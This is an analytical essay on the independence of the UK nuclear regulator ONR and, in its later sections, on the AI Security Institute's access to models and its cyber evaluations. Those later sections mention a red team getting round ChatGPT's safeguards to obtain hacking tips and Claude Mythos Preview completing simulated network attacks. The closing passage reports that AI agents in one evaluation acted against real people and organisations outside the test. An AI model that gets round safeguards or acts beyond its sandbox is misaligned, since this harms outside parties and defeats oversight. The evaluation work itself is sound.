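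The inspector partly made up for this by comparing EDF's results with physical tests. EDF predicted that control rod channels would bend by up to 10 millimetres in normal operation, while full-size rigs showed that rods could tolerate 20 to 30 millimetres of bending in similarly shaped channels. EDF had built the rigs too, but a physical test is harder to bias than a computer model. ONR had to rely more on the model for earthquakes.

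A second model of the whole core might have taken years to build, and Hunterston B had little time left. Such a model would be more useful at AGRs with longer to run. ONR has since assessed a long-term safety case for the same type of cracking. The assessment, *EC 371321 / 371221 Long Term KWR Cracking Safety Case Graphite Assessment*, still includes the advisory committee in its list of abbreviations.

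## Independence from government: the 2013 Act and the 2026 change of sponsor

In 2019 ONR defended the Hunterston B restarts by pointing to its statutory role, which it had held in its own right for only five years. Until April 2014 it was part of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), its inspectors were civil servants, and some of the functions it carried out belonged in law to ministers. The Energy Act 2013 made it a separate public corporation. Under the Act ministers cannot decide whether a reactor is safe enough to run, but they have considerable control over ONR's board, priorities and money. Since August 2026 most of that control has belonged to the energy department, which also wants Britain to build more nuclear power stations.

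### From the Windscale fire to a public corporation

In October 1957 a reactor that made plutonium for Britain's nuclear weapons caught fire at Windscale, now part of the Sellafield site in Cumbria. The UK Atomic Energy Authority, a state body, ran the reactor with no outside regulator. Parliament introduced licences for nuclear sites in 1959, and the government set up an inspectorate to enforce them. The inspectorate, later called the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, joined HSE in the 1970s.

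Interest in nuclear power declined around the world from the 1980s. Colleges ran fewer specialist courses, fewer graduates had nuclear training, and the average age of inspectors rose, according to the Department of Energy and Climate Change's *Creation of the Statutory Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR)* (2011), an official assessment of the reform's costs and benefits. By 2005 the staff shortage seems to have affected inspections. *Oldbury safety inspections hit by staff crisis* (2005), by the campaign group Stop Hinkley, said the inspectorate had cut back its visits to power stations after a recruitment campaign failed and inspectors began working to rule.

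In 2008 Tim Stone, a government adviser on energy, reviewed nuclear regulation for the energy secretary. He found that the inspectorate had 169 trained inspectors and needed 228, according to Personnel Today's *25% pay increase needed to meet nuclear safety watchdog recruitment target*. He recommended paying new recruits 25% more. The inspectorate was hiring temporary staff and relying on French and American regulators for some of its work. According to the union Prospect's *Nuclear inspectors welcome call for pay boost*, 50 inspectors were due to retire within five years, and the inspectorate, which employed only 170 people, had to hire about 100 in that time.

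Stone also wanted the regulator to have its own governing body and more freedom over its finances and organisation. He asked the government to consider making it responsible for regulating radioactive transport too. The government consulted on these ideas in 2009 and published a draft order in March 2010, but ran out of parliamentary time before the general election. In February 2011 the new government promised a statutory regulator. As a stopgap, it turned HSE's nuclear staff into an agency called the Office for Nuclear Regulation that April.

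HSE took over the government's nuclear security and safeguards offices in 2007, and the transport team followed in October 2011. Parliament passed the Energy Act in December 2013, and ONR became a public corporation on 1 April 2014. ONR published a new enforcement policy at about the same time (Occupational Health & Safety, *HSE Nuclear Regulation Unit Becoming Independent*, 2014).

### Pay came before independence

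The energy department's 2011 assessment gave two examples of problems with the interim agency. As part of the civil service, it could not attract and keep staff in a competitive international market. It also carried out functions, such as security regulation, that legally belonged to the energy secretary. HSE did this work for the energy secretary under a series of agreements, so the minister who wanted new reactors was also legally responsible for part of their regulation.

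Pay was probably the stronger motive. Stone's review arose from the government's ambition to make Britain the best place in the world to invest in new nuclear power stations, which it would struggle to do without enough inspectors to assess them. None of his three main recommendations concerned protection from ministers. Respondents to the 2009 consultation agreed that solving the inspectorate's difficulties required a change in the law.

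The government had already raised inspectors' pay twice within the civil service, in 2007 and 2008/9. The inspectorate also opened offices in London and Cheltenham, where it expected to find recruits. Many more inspectors joined, but the inspectorate still had a substantial number of vacancies in 2011. A statutory body, however, could set salaries itself without asking for an exception each time.

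The department's figures are consistent with this. It expected the new body to cost £8.7 million a year more to run, with salaries making up a large part of the increase. It estimated a net benefit of £25.7 million over ten years, within a range from a £21 million loss to a £100 million gain. All the benefits it priced came from time savings, on the assumption that existing reactors would return to service two days sooner each year and that the first new reactor would open a month earlier, in 2018. Britain has still not opened a new reactor, so that part of the benefit did not arrive when expected. The department also expected greater public confidence in ONR's decisions, but did not price it.

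The argument for separating ONR from the promoters of nuclear power became more prominent after the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, a month after the government announced the new body. Japan's nuclear regulator had been part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In his October 2011 report on the accident, Britain's Chief Nuclear Inspector recommended that the new law allow ONR to show clearly that it was independent of organisations that promote or use nuclear energy. *Energy Act*, a later UK government policy brief, cites this advice and the shortage of inspectors in support of the reform.

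### What the Energy Act 2013 set up

The Act gives ONR five purposes: nuclear safety, ordinary health and safety on nuclear sites, nuclear security, safeguards and the transport of radioactive material. Promoting nuclear power is not one of them. The safety purpose does not cover submarine reactors, and the security purpose does not cover defence sites, according to the explanatory notes published as the Department of Energy and Climate Change's *Energy Act 2013* (2013).

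ONR is not part of the Crown, and its employees are not civil servants. It sets their pay and conditions, the freedom Stone had wanted. The Official Secrets Act still applies to them as if they were Crown servants.

Under Schedule 7 to the *Energy Act 2013*, ONR's board can have up to 11 members, of whom no more than four are executives. The Secretary of State appoints up to six members: the chair and up to five other non-executives. HSE can appoint one more. The board appoints the executives, but the Secretary of State must approve its choice of chief executive and Chief Nuclear Inspector.

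The Secretary of State cannot dismiss a non-executive for disagreeing with the government. The permitted reasons include bankruptcy, a criminal conviction, six months' absence without permission, a harmful conflict of interest, misbehaviour and unfitness for the job. A minister who wanted a more cooperative board could still replace members when their terms end. One non-executive left in 2025/26 after a five-year term, so a government that lasted a full Parliament might be able to replace most of the board.

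Board members also have little say in individual cases. Only ONR's staff, its inspectors, or a committee made up entirely of staff and inspectors can make a regulatory decision about a particular site, so the chair had no vote on whether Hunterston B could restart.

ONR's independence is weaker because it has combined the posts of Chief Nuclear Inspector and chief executive, which the Act allows. The board sets the chief executive's performance objectives, and a minister must agree the pay for the combined job, according to ONR. The most senior person making safety decisions therefore depends on ministers, and on a board that ministers mostly choose, for the job, its targets and its pay. If the posts were separate, the board could press the chief executive about costs and delays without pressing the person responsible for safety decisions.

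### What ministers can and cannot direct

Section 92 of the Act, reproduced in *Part 3 Nuclear Regulation*, allows the Secretary of State to give ONR binding instructions, called directions, about how it carries out its functions. A direction can modify a function, but it can add a new one only in the interests of national security.

Neither power extends to a regulatory decision in a particular case. The *Energy Act 2013 Explanatory Notes* (2013) explain that this is to prevent ministers from overruling ONR's expertise in individual circumstances. For example, the Secretary of State could order ONR to review its licence conditions, but not to let EDF restart Hartlepool.

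The one exception is for nuclear security, where the Secretary of State can tell ONR what to do at a particular plant if exceptional national security circumstances justify it. This could happen, for example, if the government received intelligence about a threat to the plant. The Secretary of State must normally lay directions before Parliament, but if publishing one of these would harm national security, Parliament receives only a note that it exists and its date.

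A general direction could still change the result of individual cases. In the earlier example, a £5 million pump would prevent £2 million of harm on the licensee's original figures. If the Secretary of State directed ONR not to demand any safety measure that cost more than twice its benefit, ONR would have to stop asking for the pump, even though the direction did not mention the plant. The licensee's duty under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which the courts interpret, would not change, but ONR would have stopped enforcing part of it.

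The idea is plausible, because Fingleton wanted ministers to direct ONR to treat sufficiently small risks as already ALARP. Such a direction could be a legitimate way for an elected government to decide how much risk the public should accept, and Parliament would see it. A direction that used general words but fitted only one pending decision would be harder to judge. Perhaps only a court could settle whether it concerned a particular case.

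The Secretary of State also has a less noticeable power to modify ONR's strategy and annual plan when approving them, after consulting ONR. ONR must then follow the strategy and take all reasonable steps to follow the plan. A minister could use this power to prioritise small modular reactors over ageing power stations, which might leave ONR with fewer specialists to examine another case like Hunterston B.

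Other powers are more balanced. The Secretary of State makes nuclear regulations but must normally consult ONR first. ONR needs the Secretary of State's approval to issue a code of practice, but the minister cannot modify the draft without ONR's consent. Ministers must also report to Parliament each year on how they have used their powers over ONR. The UK government's *Energy Act 2013 Pt3 Annual Report 2025* (2025) was the eleventh of these reports.

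### Who pays for ONR

ONR depends little on the Treasury. In 2025/26, £99.5 million of its £105.5 million income (94%) came from charges. The Act lets ministers set the size of the grant that pays for prosecutions and other work ONR cannot charge for, but they could do little damage by withholding it. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) also paid ONR to prepare for the possible use of nuclear-powered civilian ships, work for which there are few, if any, companies to charge.

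The drawback is that ONR depends on the industry instead. Two dutyholders, unnamed in its accounts, paid about 56% of the charges, or £56 million. That is an average of £28 million each, enough to pay for about 240 of ONR's 658 staff. One of them is probably the state-owned Sellafield Ltd, which runs Britain's most hazardous nuclear site, so taxpayers probably provide some of the money that seems to come from the industry.

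These companies cannot easily use their payments to put pressure on ONR. They pay under rules that the Secretary of State sets, and they cannot switch to another regulator. Late payment would not be a serious threat either. ONR planned to bill licensees quarterly, so if the two largest payers each missed a bill, it would be about £14 million short. The Act originally let ONR borrow up to £35 million for such purposes, but only with the Secretary of State's consent.

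It would be a bigger problem if a large payer closed its sites, since ONR would lose the income that had supported some of its specialists, even if it still needed their skills for other work. Cost recovery also makes it hard to prepare for new technology, because somebody has to pay inspectors to learn about a reactor before its designer applies for an assessment.

ONR charges for its inspectors' time, so a longer assessment costs the customer more and raises ONR's income. This gives ONR no financial reason to be lenient with a large customer, but also little financial reason to finish quickly. In response to the 2025 review, ONR is now reconsidering how it raises money. Its board has received a paper setting out options, and ONR wants a simpler system that leaves it more room to invest.

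### Independence in practice

Legal and financial protection helps only if ONR's staff know enough to disagree with a company or a minister. ONR is better placed to do this than its predecessor, which had 169 trained inspectors in 2008, while ONR has employed more than 400 who previously worked in the industry. These figures exaggerate the growth because ONR also took on more subjects, but it no longer seems to need foreign regulators for its ordinary work.

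ONR's record of independence on individual sites is also fairly good. It moved Hartlepool to its highest attention level although the government wanted more electricity from nuclear power, and it spent five years assessing the UK HPR1000 before accepting the design. These decisions do not rule out private pressure from ministers, but a compliant regulator would probably have acted differently.

ONR has less freedom over its general approach. Burges Salmon's *Unlocking the future* describes how, in November 2025, the Prime Minister issued a "strategic steer" to the nuclear sector and the government published nine principles for applying ALARP. In March 2026 the government wrote to regulators, asking them to review their processes and incentives, to reduce delay, and to reply within six months. Ministers must lay directions before Parliament, but this rule did not apply because neither the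 steer nor the letter was a direction.

ONR's language has changed as well. Its chief executive, Mike Finnerty, called ONR "an enabling regulator" when he welcomed the government's plans, according to World Nuclear News' *UK implementing nuclear regulatory review recommendations*. In its latest annual report, ONR says it needs to adapt to support the government's growth agenda while maintaining rigorous safety standards.

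A regulator should listen when ministers say it is too slow. It is harder to know whether a general change of attitude affects an individual inspector's decisions. An inspector deciding whether to accept a submission or ask for another calculation may remember that the government wants faster decisions, even though nobody has given an order that Parliament could examine.

### The move to the energy department

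A sponsor department is the ministry that answers to Parliament for a public body, appoints its board and pays its grant. ONR's sponsor from 2014 was DWP, which was also responsible for HSE. On 2 July 2026 the Prime Minister announced that sponsorship would move to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ) on 1 August.

The written statement, in Hansard's *Written Statements* (2026), is three short paragraphs long. The government could make the change so simply because the Energy Act gives its powers to "the Secretary of State", which in British law can mean any minister with that title. Parliament had never required ONR's sponsor to be separate from the energy department. Governments often rearrange responsibilities like this. Later in July, for instance, the government announced it was moving its engagement with AISI to the Cabinet Office, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI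 policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026).

Before the change of sponsor, DESNZ already answered to Parliament for the civil nuclear regulatory framework, according to ONR's *MoU ONR DESNZ*, and the two departments shared the Act's ministerial powers. ONR's *Working with government* lists the main powers that moved.

| Responsibility | Until 31 July 2026 | From 1 August 2026 |
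|---|---|---|
| Policy on civil nuclear regulation | DESNZ | DESNZ |
| Board-level appointments | Mainly DWP | DESNZ |
| ONR's grant | DWP | DESNZ |
| Safety decisions about particular sites | ONR | ONR |

The government justified the move by saying that DESNZ, which leads on civil nuclear policy, would be best placed to ensure that regulation was proportionate and suited to Britain's long-term nuclear ambitions. It presented the move as part of its response to the 2025 review.

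There is a sensible argument for a single department. If ONR lacked the people to assess a reactor design, DESNZ would see the delay, but DWP controlled the grant and most of the appointments. DWP works mainly on pensions and benefits, so it had little reason to make nuclear regulation a priority. A sponsor that needs ONR's assessments has more reason to make sure ONR can hire enough specialists.

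However, the old arrangement does not seem to have been failing. The UK government reviewed ONR in 2022 and made no recommendations about its form, functions or powers.

The government said the change would not affect ONR's statutory independence. ONR's *New administrative sponsorship change for ONR* (2026) said the same of its legal powers and the way it regulates. Both statements are accurate about the law, since section 92 still protects individual decisions and ministers still need one of the listed reasons to dismiss a board member. But these protections already existed, and the Prime Minister's statement added no others to make up for the loss of a separate sponsor.

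The main objection is that DESNZ has an interest in the result of ONR's work. In the UK government's *Overhaul of nuclear system to speed up building and cut costs*, ministers promised a "golden age of nuclear" and listed Sizewell C, Hinkley Point C and small modular reactors at Wylfa among their projects. The government is also a shareholder in Sizewell C, whose construction ONR regulates. If ONR found a serious problem there, DESNZ, which appoints ONR's chair, would have to explain the resulting delay and might have to help pay for it.

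DWP had no nuclear programme, so it could appoint a cautious chair or defend ONR's budget after an unpopular decision without harming its own work. DESNZ may do both, but it will have a reason not to, because either could delay its nuclear programme. People who distrusted the decision to restart Hunterston B may also find ONR's assurances harder to believe now that its sponsor has an interest in keeping reactors running.

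The ministers who gave the assurance soon left their posts. By 21 July, Andy Burnham had become Prime Minister and Miatta Fahnbulleh had replaced Ed Miliband as energy secretary, according to Evison (2026), in *New Energy Secretary as Alexander stays at transport*. Fahnbulleh had been a junior minister in the department until September 2025. A government can easily drop an assurance, so ONR's independence depends more on the Act.

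### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

The UK is a party to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty that covers civil nuclear power stations on land. Under Article 8(2), each country must take appropriate steps to keep the functions of its regulator effectively separate from those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy.

DESNZ is such a body. It has a programme of new reactors and sponsors the UK Atomic Energy Authority, which now works mainly on fusion. When the government made DESNZ the Authority's sponsor in 2023, Hansard (2023) recorded that the arrangement would help the energy secretary to position the UK as a leader in sustainable nuclear energy.

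Even so, the change of sponsor probably does not breach the Convention. Article 8(2) concerns the separation of functions and does not require the regulator and the promoter to answer to different ministers. ONR has its own legal identity, staff and income, and DESNZ cannot decide whether a plant is safe. In one respect the separation is better than before 2014, when the energy secretary legally held some of the regulatory functions that HSE carried out.

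The word "effectively" leaves room for doubt, because a regulator could have separate functions on paper and still be reluctant to upset the department that chooses its board and contributes to its budget. The Convention also requires countries to give their regulators adequate authority, competence and resources. Supporters of the move could say that DESNZ is more likely than DWP to provide the resources, but critics could reply that funding from a department that promotes nuclear power makes the regulator less independent.

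No court is likely to settle the argument, because the Convention relies mainly on countries reviewing one another's reports. The UK government included a chapter on Article 8 in its fifth report, and its next one will have to describe the new arrangement. Reviewers could reasonably ask who in DESNZ handles ONR's appointments and budget, and whether the same officials are responsible for getting reactors built. Keeping those jobs separate would be an easy safeguard, and Parliament could provide a stronger one by holding hearings before ministers appoint ONR's chair.

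### The 2025 review's plan for nuclear regulators

The change of sponsor was a small part of a larger reform. Fingleton's 2025 review criticised how ONR judges risk and also proposed changing which bodies make the decisions. One nuclear project can involve several regulators, including ONR, the Environment Agency and, for defence work, the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, which is part of the Ministry of Defence.

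Regulators' demands can conflict. For example, the Environment Agency might ask for an extra filter to reduce a plant's emissions, but the workers who change the filter would receive a higher dose of radiation. If another regulator objected to the filter for that reason, the designer would have to negotiate with both. Under a "lead regulator" model, one regulator coordinates the decision.

Fingleton saw this as a first step towards a Commission for Nuclear Regulation, which would take over decisions now spread among regulators and planning bodies. A commission could weigh the filter's effect on workers against its effect on the public and give one answer. But people outside it might find it harder to see disagreements between specialists, which are often a sign that a question needs more work. The choice of its members would also matter more, because a minister who influenced the commission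 would influence every nuclear decision.

The taskforce was not entirely neutral. Fingleton thanked a supporting team from DESNZ and the Ministry of Defence, the departments responsible for Britain's civil and military nuclear programmes. This is a reason to examine the taskforce's institutional proposals on their merits, but it does not make the review's criticisms wrong. Its members included people with long technical experience.

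The government accepted the principle of all 47 recommendations in November 2025 and published a detailed response in March 2026. In the *Government Response to the Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (UK Parliament, 2026), the government agreed that the current system is fragmented, slow and overly cautious. It decided to introduce the lead regulator model straight away and to merge the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator into ONR.

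The merger could increase independence in defence work, because the defence regulator would leave the Ministry of Defence, whose submarines and weapons sites it oversees. But the merger will be difficult under the present Act, since ONR's safety purpose excludes submarine reactors. Ministers have also promised "appropriate national security safeguards", which could allow the ministry to keep some control.

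The government also plans to give ONR a secondary mandate in law to support growth, energy and national security through the nuclear sector, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*. Unlike the change of sponsor, this would alter ONR's functions. It raises a more serious question under Article 8(2) because part of ONR's own job would be to help the industry grow.

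Ministers could answer that the mandate would be secondary to safety, but it could still affect safety decisions under ALARP. A secondary mandate works well where safety has a fixed pass mark, because the regulator can check the mark before it considers growth. ALARP has no such mark, so in the pump example a duty to support growth could lead an inspector to choose the factor of two that lets the licensee decline the pump. The government's planned definition of "grossly disproportionate" could reduce this risk if it settled the factor first. Otherwise the mandate might determine the outcome of cases in which ONR believed it was considering only safety.

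### Progress by autumn 2026

In its latest annual report, ONR said that work on the lead regulator model had progressed well. In September the regulators told ministers which changes they had made or planned to make to speed up licensing, according to World Nuclear News (*UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms*, 2026).

The government has been slower with its own tasks. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations, as Wangmo reported on 30 September. It also found that departments were missing their own revised deadlines, and that clarifications on risk and on the release of sites were more than 90 days late. The government's deadline for the other 37 recommendations, the end of 2027, was 15 months away. The University of Manchester's Dalton Nuclear Institute had already pointed out in *A radical reset* that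 the government had given little detail about how it would carry out the recommendations.

The secondary mandate needs an Act of Parliament, and the commission almost certainly does too. In June the energy minister Michael Shanks said that DESNZ was working on a Nuclear Regulation Bill and would introduce it when parliamentary time allowed, according to Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Power* (2026). An earlier government also cited a lack of parliamentary time for not putting its draft order to Parliament, and Stone's reforms were then delayed by four years.

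The delay gives Parliament a chance to decide whether a department that promotes nuclear power should sponsor the nuclear regulator. Parliament did not have that chance when the Prime Minister moved ONR by written statement. But DESNZ is preparing the Bill, so it will write the first draft of any limits on its own powers as sponsor.

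## The AI Security Institute: a testing team inside a government department

AISI is a team of officials and specialists inside central government. Like ONR, it changed department in the summer of 2026, but no Act of Parliament sets out its job or limits what ministers can tell it to do.

### From taskforce to Cabinet Office

The government created the Foundation Model Taskforce in 2023 and soon renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. It became the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit that November, according to the government's biography of AISI's chief strategy officer, *Nate Burnikell*. The institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

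When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it said that AISI would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyber attacks and crime, and would not study bias or freedom of speech (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*). AISI also gained a team to research criminal misuse with the Home Office. The technology secretary said that AISI's work would not change.

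In July 2026 the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector, according to the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*. AISI's website still describes the institute as part of DSIT.

Henry de Zoete became AISI's director in August 2026, when Burnikell became chief strategy officer, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). De Zoete was the Prime Minister's AI adviser until July 2024 and led the work to set up the institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. He is at least its third director in less than three years. Adam Beaumont, who had led AI work at the intelligence agency GCHQ, succeeded the founding director, Oliver Ilott, on an interim basis, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires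 ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.

Ian Hogarth chairs AISI. In September the government appointed Jade Leung, previously AISI's chief technology officer, as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She also became security adviser to the AI Taskforce, a new unit at the centre of government that works on AI strategy. Neither the chair nor the vice-chair has statutory protection from dismissal like that of ONR's non-executives.

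Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, is responsible for AISI and attends cabinet. He works in both the Cabinet Office and the business department, and the government wants the AI Taskforce to find opportunities for growth. He therefore promotes the technology that AISI tests, much as ONR's new sponsor promotes nuclear power. Unlike ONR's sponsor, he is not legally barred from giving instructions about a particular case.

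At least one parliamentary committee has found AISI hard to reach. In July 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), wrote in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that AISI took almost two months to respond and then proposed a date when MPs would be away. AISI changed department and director around the same time, which may explain some of the delay. The law provides for ONR's board and accounts, so Parliament has regular documents to question even when a meeting falls through.

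### Staff and budget

*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Indian Express, put AISI's workforce at roughly 100 in May 2026, without separating technical staff from the rest. They came from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old computer scientist, led the team that tries to get round models' safeguards. To compete with AI companies for such people, AISI adds a technical allowance to the civil service salaries of some specialists.

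Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article from September 2026, put AISI's annual budget at about £66 million and said the government had given it £240 million in 2025, enough for a little over three and a half years at that rate. The New York Times gave a total of £360 million, presumably because it included earlier funding. AISI's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year.

In October the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Spread over four years, that would raise AISI's annual budget by about 45%, though the government could spend it faster. The same package included £100 million for a separate laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats.

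AISI's budget is about 60% of ONR's operating costs, although it has about 15% as many staff. It relies on public money instead of charges to industry, so it can study a new risk before any company asks for help. However, a Chancellor who needed savings could cut its budget.

### How AISI gets models to test

AISI shares its findings with developers but does not approve or ban their models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI*. It also has no power to demand access to models, so it relies on voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

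In return, the developers learn about weaknesses in their models. Davies's team took about six hours to get round the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT and obtain hacking tips. The team passes such results to the companies, which try to fix the weakness and report back. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as Prime Minister, says companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", and outside testing also gives a developer some credibility.

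AISI can test a model before release with the developer's cyber filters switched off, which is access that ordinary customers cannot buy. With the filters on, a refusal might mean that the model could not carry out an attack, or only that the filter had blocked it. AISI needs to know which, because a criminal may find a way round the filter.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave AISI a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, before releasing it. No other government organisation outside the United States received access for safety testing. Later that year access became less certain, mainly because of the American government:

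| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June | The US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Late July | AISI was using Mythos 5 in its cyber tests |
| 1 September | Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI |
| 12 October | Narayan said AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon |

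RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the June order. Anthropic responded by suspending the two models for all its customers. Four days after the order, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had tested Fable before its release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The September release was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from AISI before launch, according to a Financial Times report summarised in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Comparable American organisations did receive the model. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had meanwhile promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed cyber security incidents at OpenAI. Under a voluntary system, a developer can thus choose who examines its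 models.

Anthropic may have had little choice about AISI's access, though. The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites press reports that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. Narayan was confident in October that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but said that a country using someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He did not list every model AISI had received.

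If AISI lost early access, it could still test models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make a model work, because anyone can download and run these models. AISI found that two recent Chinese models of this kind, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. By testing such models, AISI could learn roughly what a leading closed model was able to do about half a year before. But attackers could have been using the closed model throughout that time, and these tests would not assess its safeguards.

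AISI has not asked for more power over developers. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it said it was not seeking to mandate requirements and wanted to help the industry develop standards. This is a sensible position for a body that depends on companies' goodwill, but that dependence makes it hard to tell whether AISI would want such powers if asking did not risk that goodwill.

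### How much of the work is in-house

AISI relies heavily on its own staff for testing. They run the tests, interpret the results and publish them. Its researchers also do original work, such as a study of AI persuasion in the journal *Science*. AISI is not mainly an intelligent customer in ONR's sense, since it usually does the analysis itself.

The description fits AISI's spending less well. If each of its 100 employees cost £150,000 a year, well above ONR's average of £116,000, the total would be £15 million, or 23% of a £66 million budget. Even with 200 employees at that cost, the share would be only 45%. ONR spends about 72% of its operating costs on staff, so by this measure it is more in-house than AISI.

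The rest of AISI's budget presumably covers computing, secure systems, buildings, grants and contracts. Some of it pays for outside expertise, through grants to outside researchers. But computing could easily account for much of it, because AISI runs models many times over on long tasks, while an inspector reading a safety case needs little computing. The gap between staff costs and budget is therefore the most AISI could be spending on outside work, and actual spending could be much lower. The estimate would change if AISI has grown since May or has not spent its whole budget.

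Much of AISI's outside help comes from partners whose main relationship with it is not commercial:

| Partner | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Models to test |
| Google DeepMind | Joint research under a memorandum of understanding |
| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Cyber security expertise and help with securing tests |
| Defence Science and Technology Laboratory | Help with assessing the risks of advanced AI |
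| Home Office | Joint research on criminal misuse |
| Laboratory for AI Security Research | Research on AI and security |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | Joint research and exchanges of staff |

The agreement with Australia dates from May 2026 (ITPro, *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*). The agreement could save work if the two institutes accept each other's tests. Britain has more experience to offer at first because Australia's institute is new.

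Most of AISI's partners are public bodies and do not sell services to AI developers, so AISI has less reason than ONR to worry about its helpers' other clients. Google is an exception, because one of its divisions does research with AISI while AISI tests the company's models. Joint research can teach AISI how a developer's systems work, but it may also make AISI's researchers reluctant to embarrass colleagues. ONR faces the same danger when it recruits from licensees.

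AISI's small staff makes it vulnerable to departures. After the break-up of DSIT, Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. If ten of AISI's 100 people left, it could lose everyone who understood a particular test. ONR can ask a framework contractor to fill a gap for a few months, but a contractor would be less useful to AISI if a developer had agreed to give access only to AISI's own staff.

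### Testing Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it feared the model could find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks around the world. AISI published its own findings six days later in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

AISI first gave Mythos Preview capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find a weakness in a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. It succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each challenge tests one skill, and a real attacker has to combine many.

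AISI had therefore built a longer test, The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attacker's goal as taking sensitive data from a protected database. It groups the steps into nine milestones, so a tester can measure how far a failed attempt got.

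AISI ran Mythos Preview on this test ten times. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of the ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps combines three complete attacks with seven much weaker attempts. The ten attempts total 220 steps, and the three complete ones account for 96 of them. The other seven therefore averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's overall average. Most of Mythos Preview's lead came from the three attempts it finished.

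Three successes in ten is also a rough estimate of the model's true success rate. A model with a true rate of 15% would succeed at least three times in ten about 18% of the time, and one with a true rate of 50% would succeed three times or fewer about 17% of the time. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 50%, and perhaps somewhat outside that range.

This uncertainty matters less to an attacker who can try repeatedly. At a success rate of 30%, five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success, and at 15% the chance would still be 56%. On a real network, however, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders.

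AISI acknowledged that the simulated network had no active defenders and few of the protections that real companies use, and that Mythos Preview faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. The model failed a second test, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the result gave little information about its ability to attack the equipment.

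The following month AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in six attempts out of ten and Cooling Tower in three out of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three out of ten. With so few attempts, Mythos Preview's rise from three to six might be partly luck, but its first successes on Cooling Tower suggest a real improvement. An evaluation applies only to the version the developer supplies. An ONR inspector can insist on seeing a plant's maintenance records, but AISI could not have required Anthropic to supply its strongest version in April.

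#### What happened to the result

AISI published the scores, a general description of the tests, their limits and basic advice for organisations, such as installing security updates and controlling access to their systems. It had described the design of The Last Ones in more detail in a separate paper. AISI says it built the test, though a contractor may have helped. Its own staff ran the evaluation.

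The technology secretary at the time said the findings had made other countries interested in working with AISI, and security experts cited them widely. The effect on Anthropic is less clear. Before AISI published anything, the company had already decided not to release the model publicly, and AISI's account does not mention any change Anthropic made in response. AISI may have shared earlier results privately, as it does when it finds weaknesses in safeguards, so the test may still have influenced Anthropic.

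In ONR's assessment of the UK HPR1000, GRS's calculation that the vessel wall would overheat led to a query, a written reply and a decision that an inspector had to justify. An adverse result from AISI starts no such process. Anthropic could have released the model to everyone the day after reading the findings. The public result still had some value because it gave customers and governments an assessment that Anthropic had not written.

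### When AISI's own tests went wrong

AISI's tests can also create risks. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data leaving a research system during a cyber evaluation. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the evaluation consisted of 122 runs with seven models, and in ten of those runs AI agents acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise.

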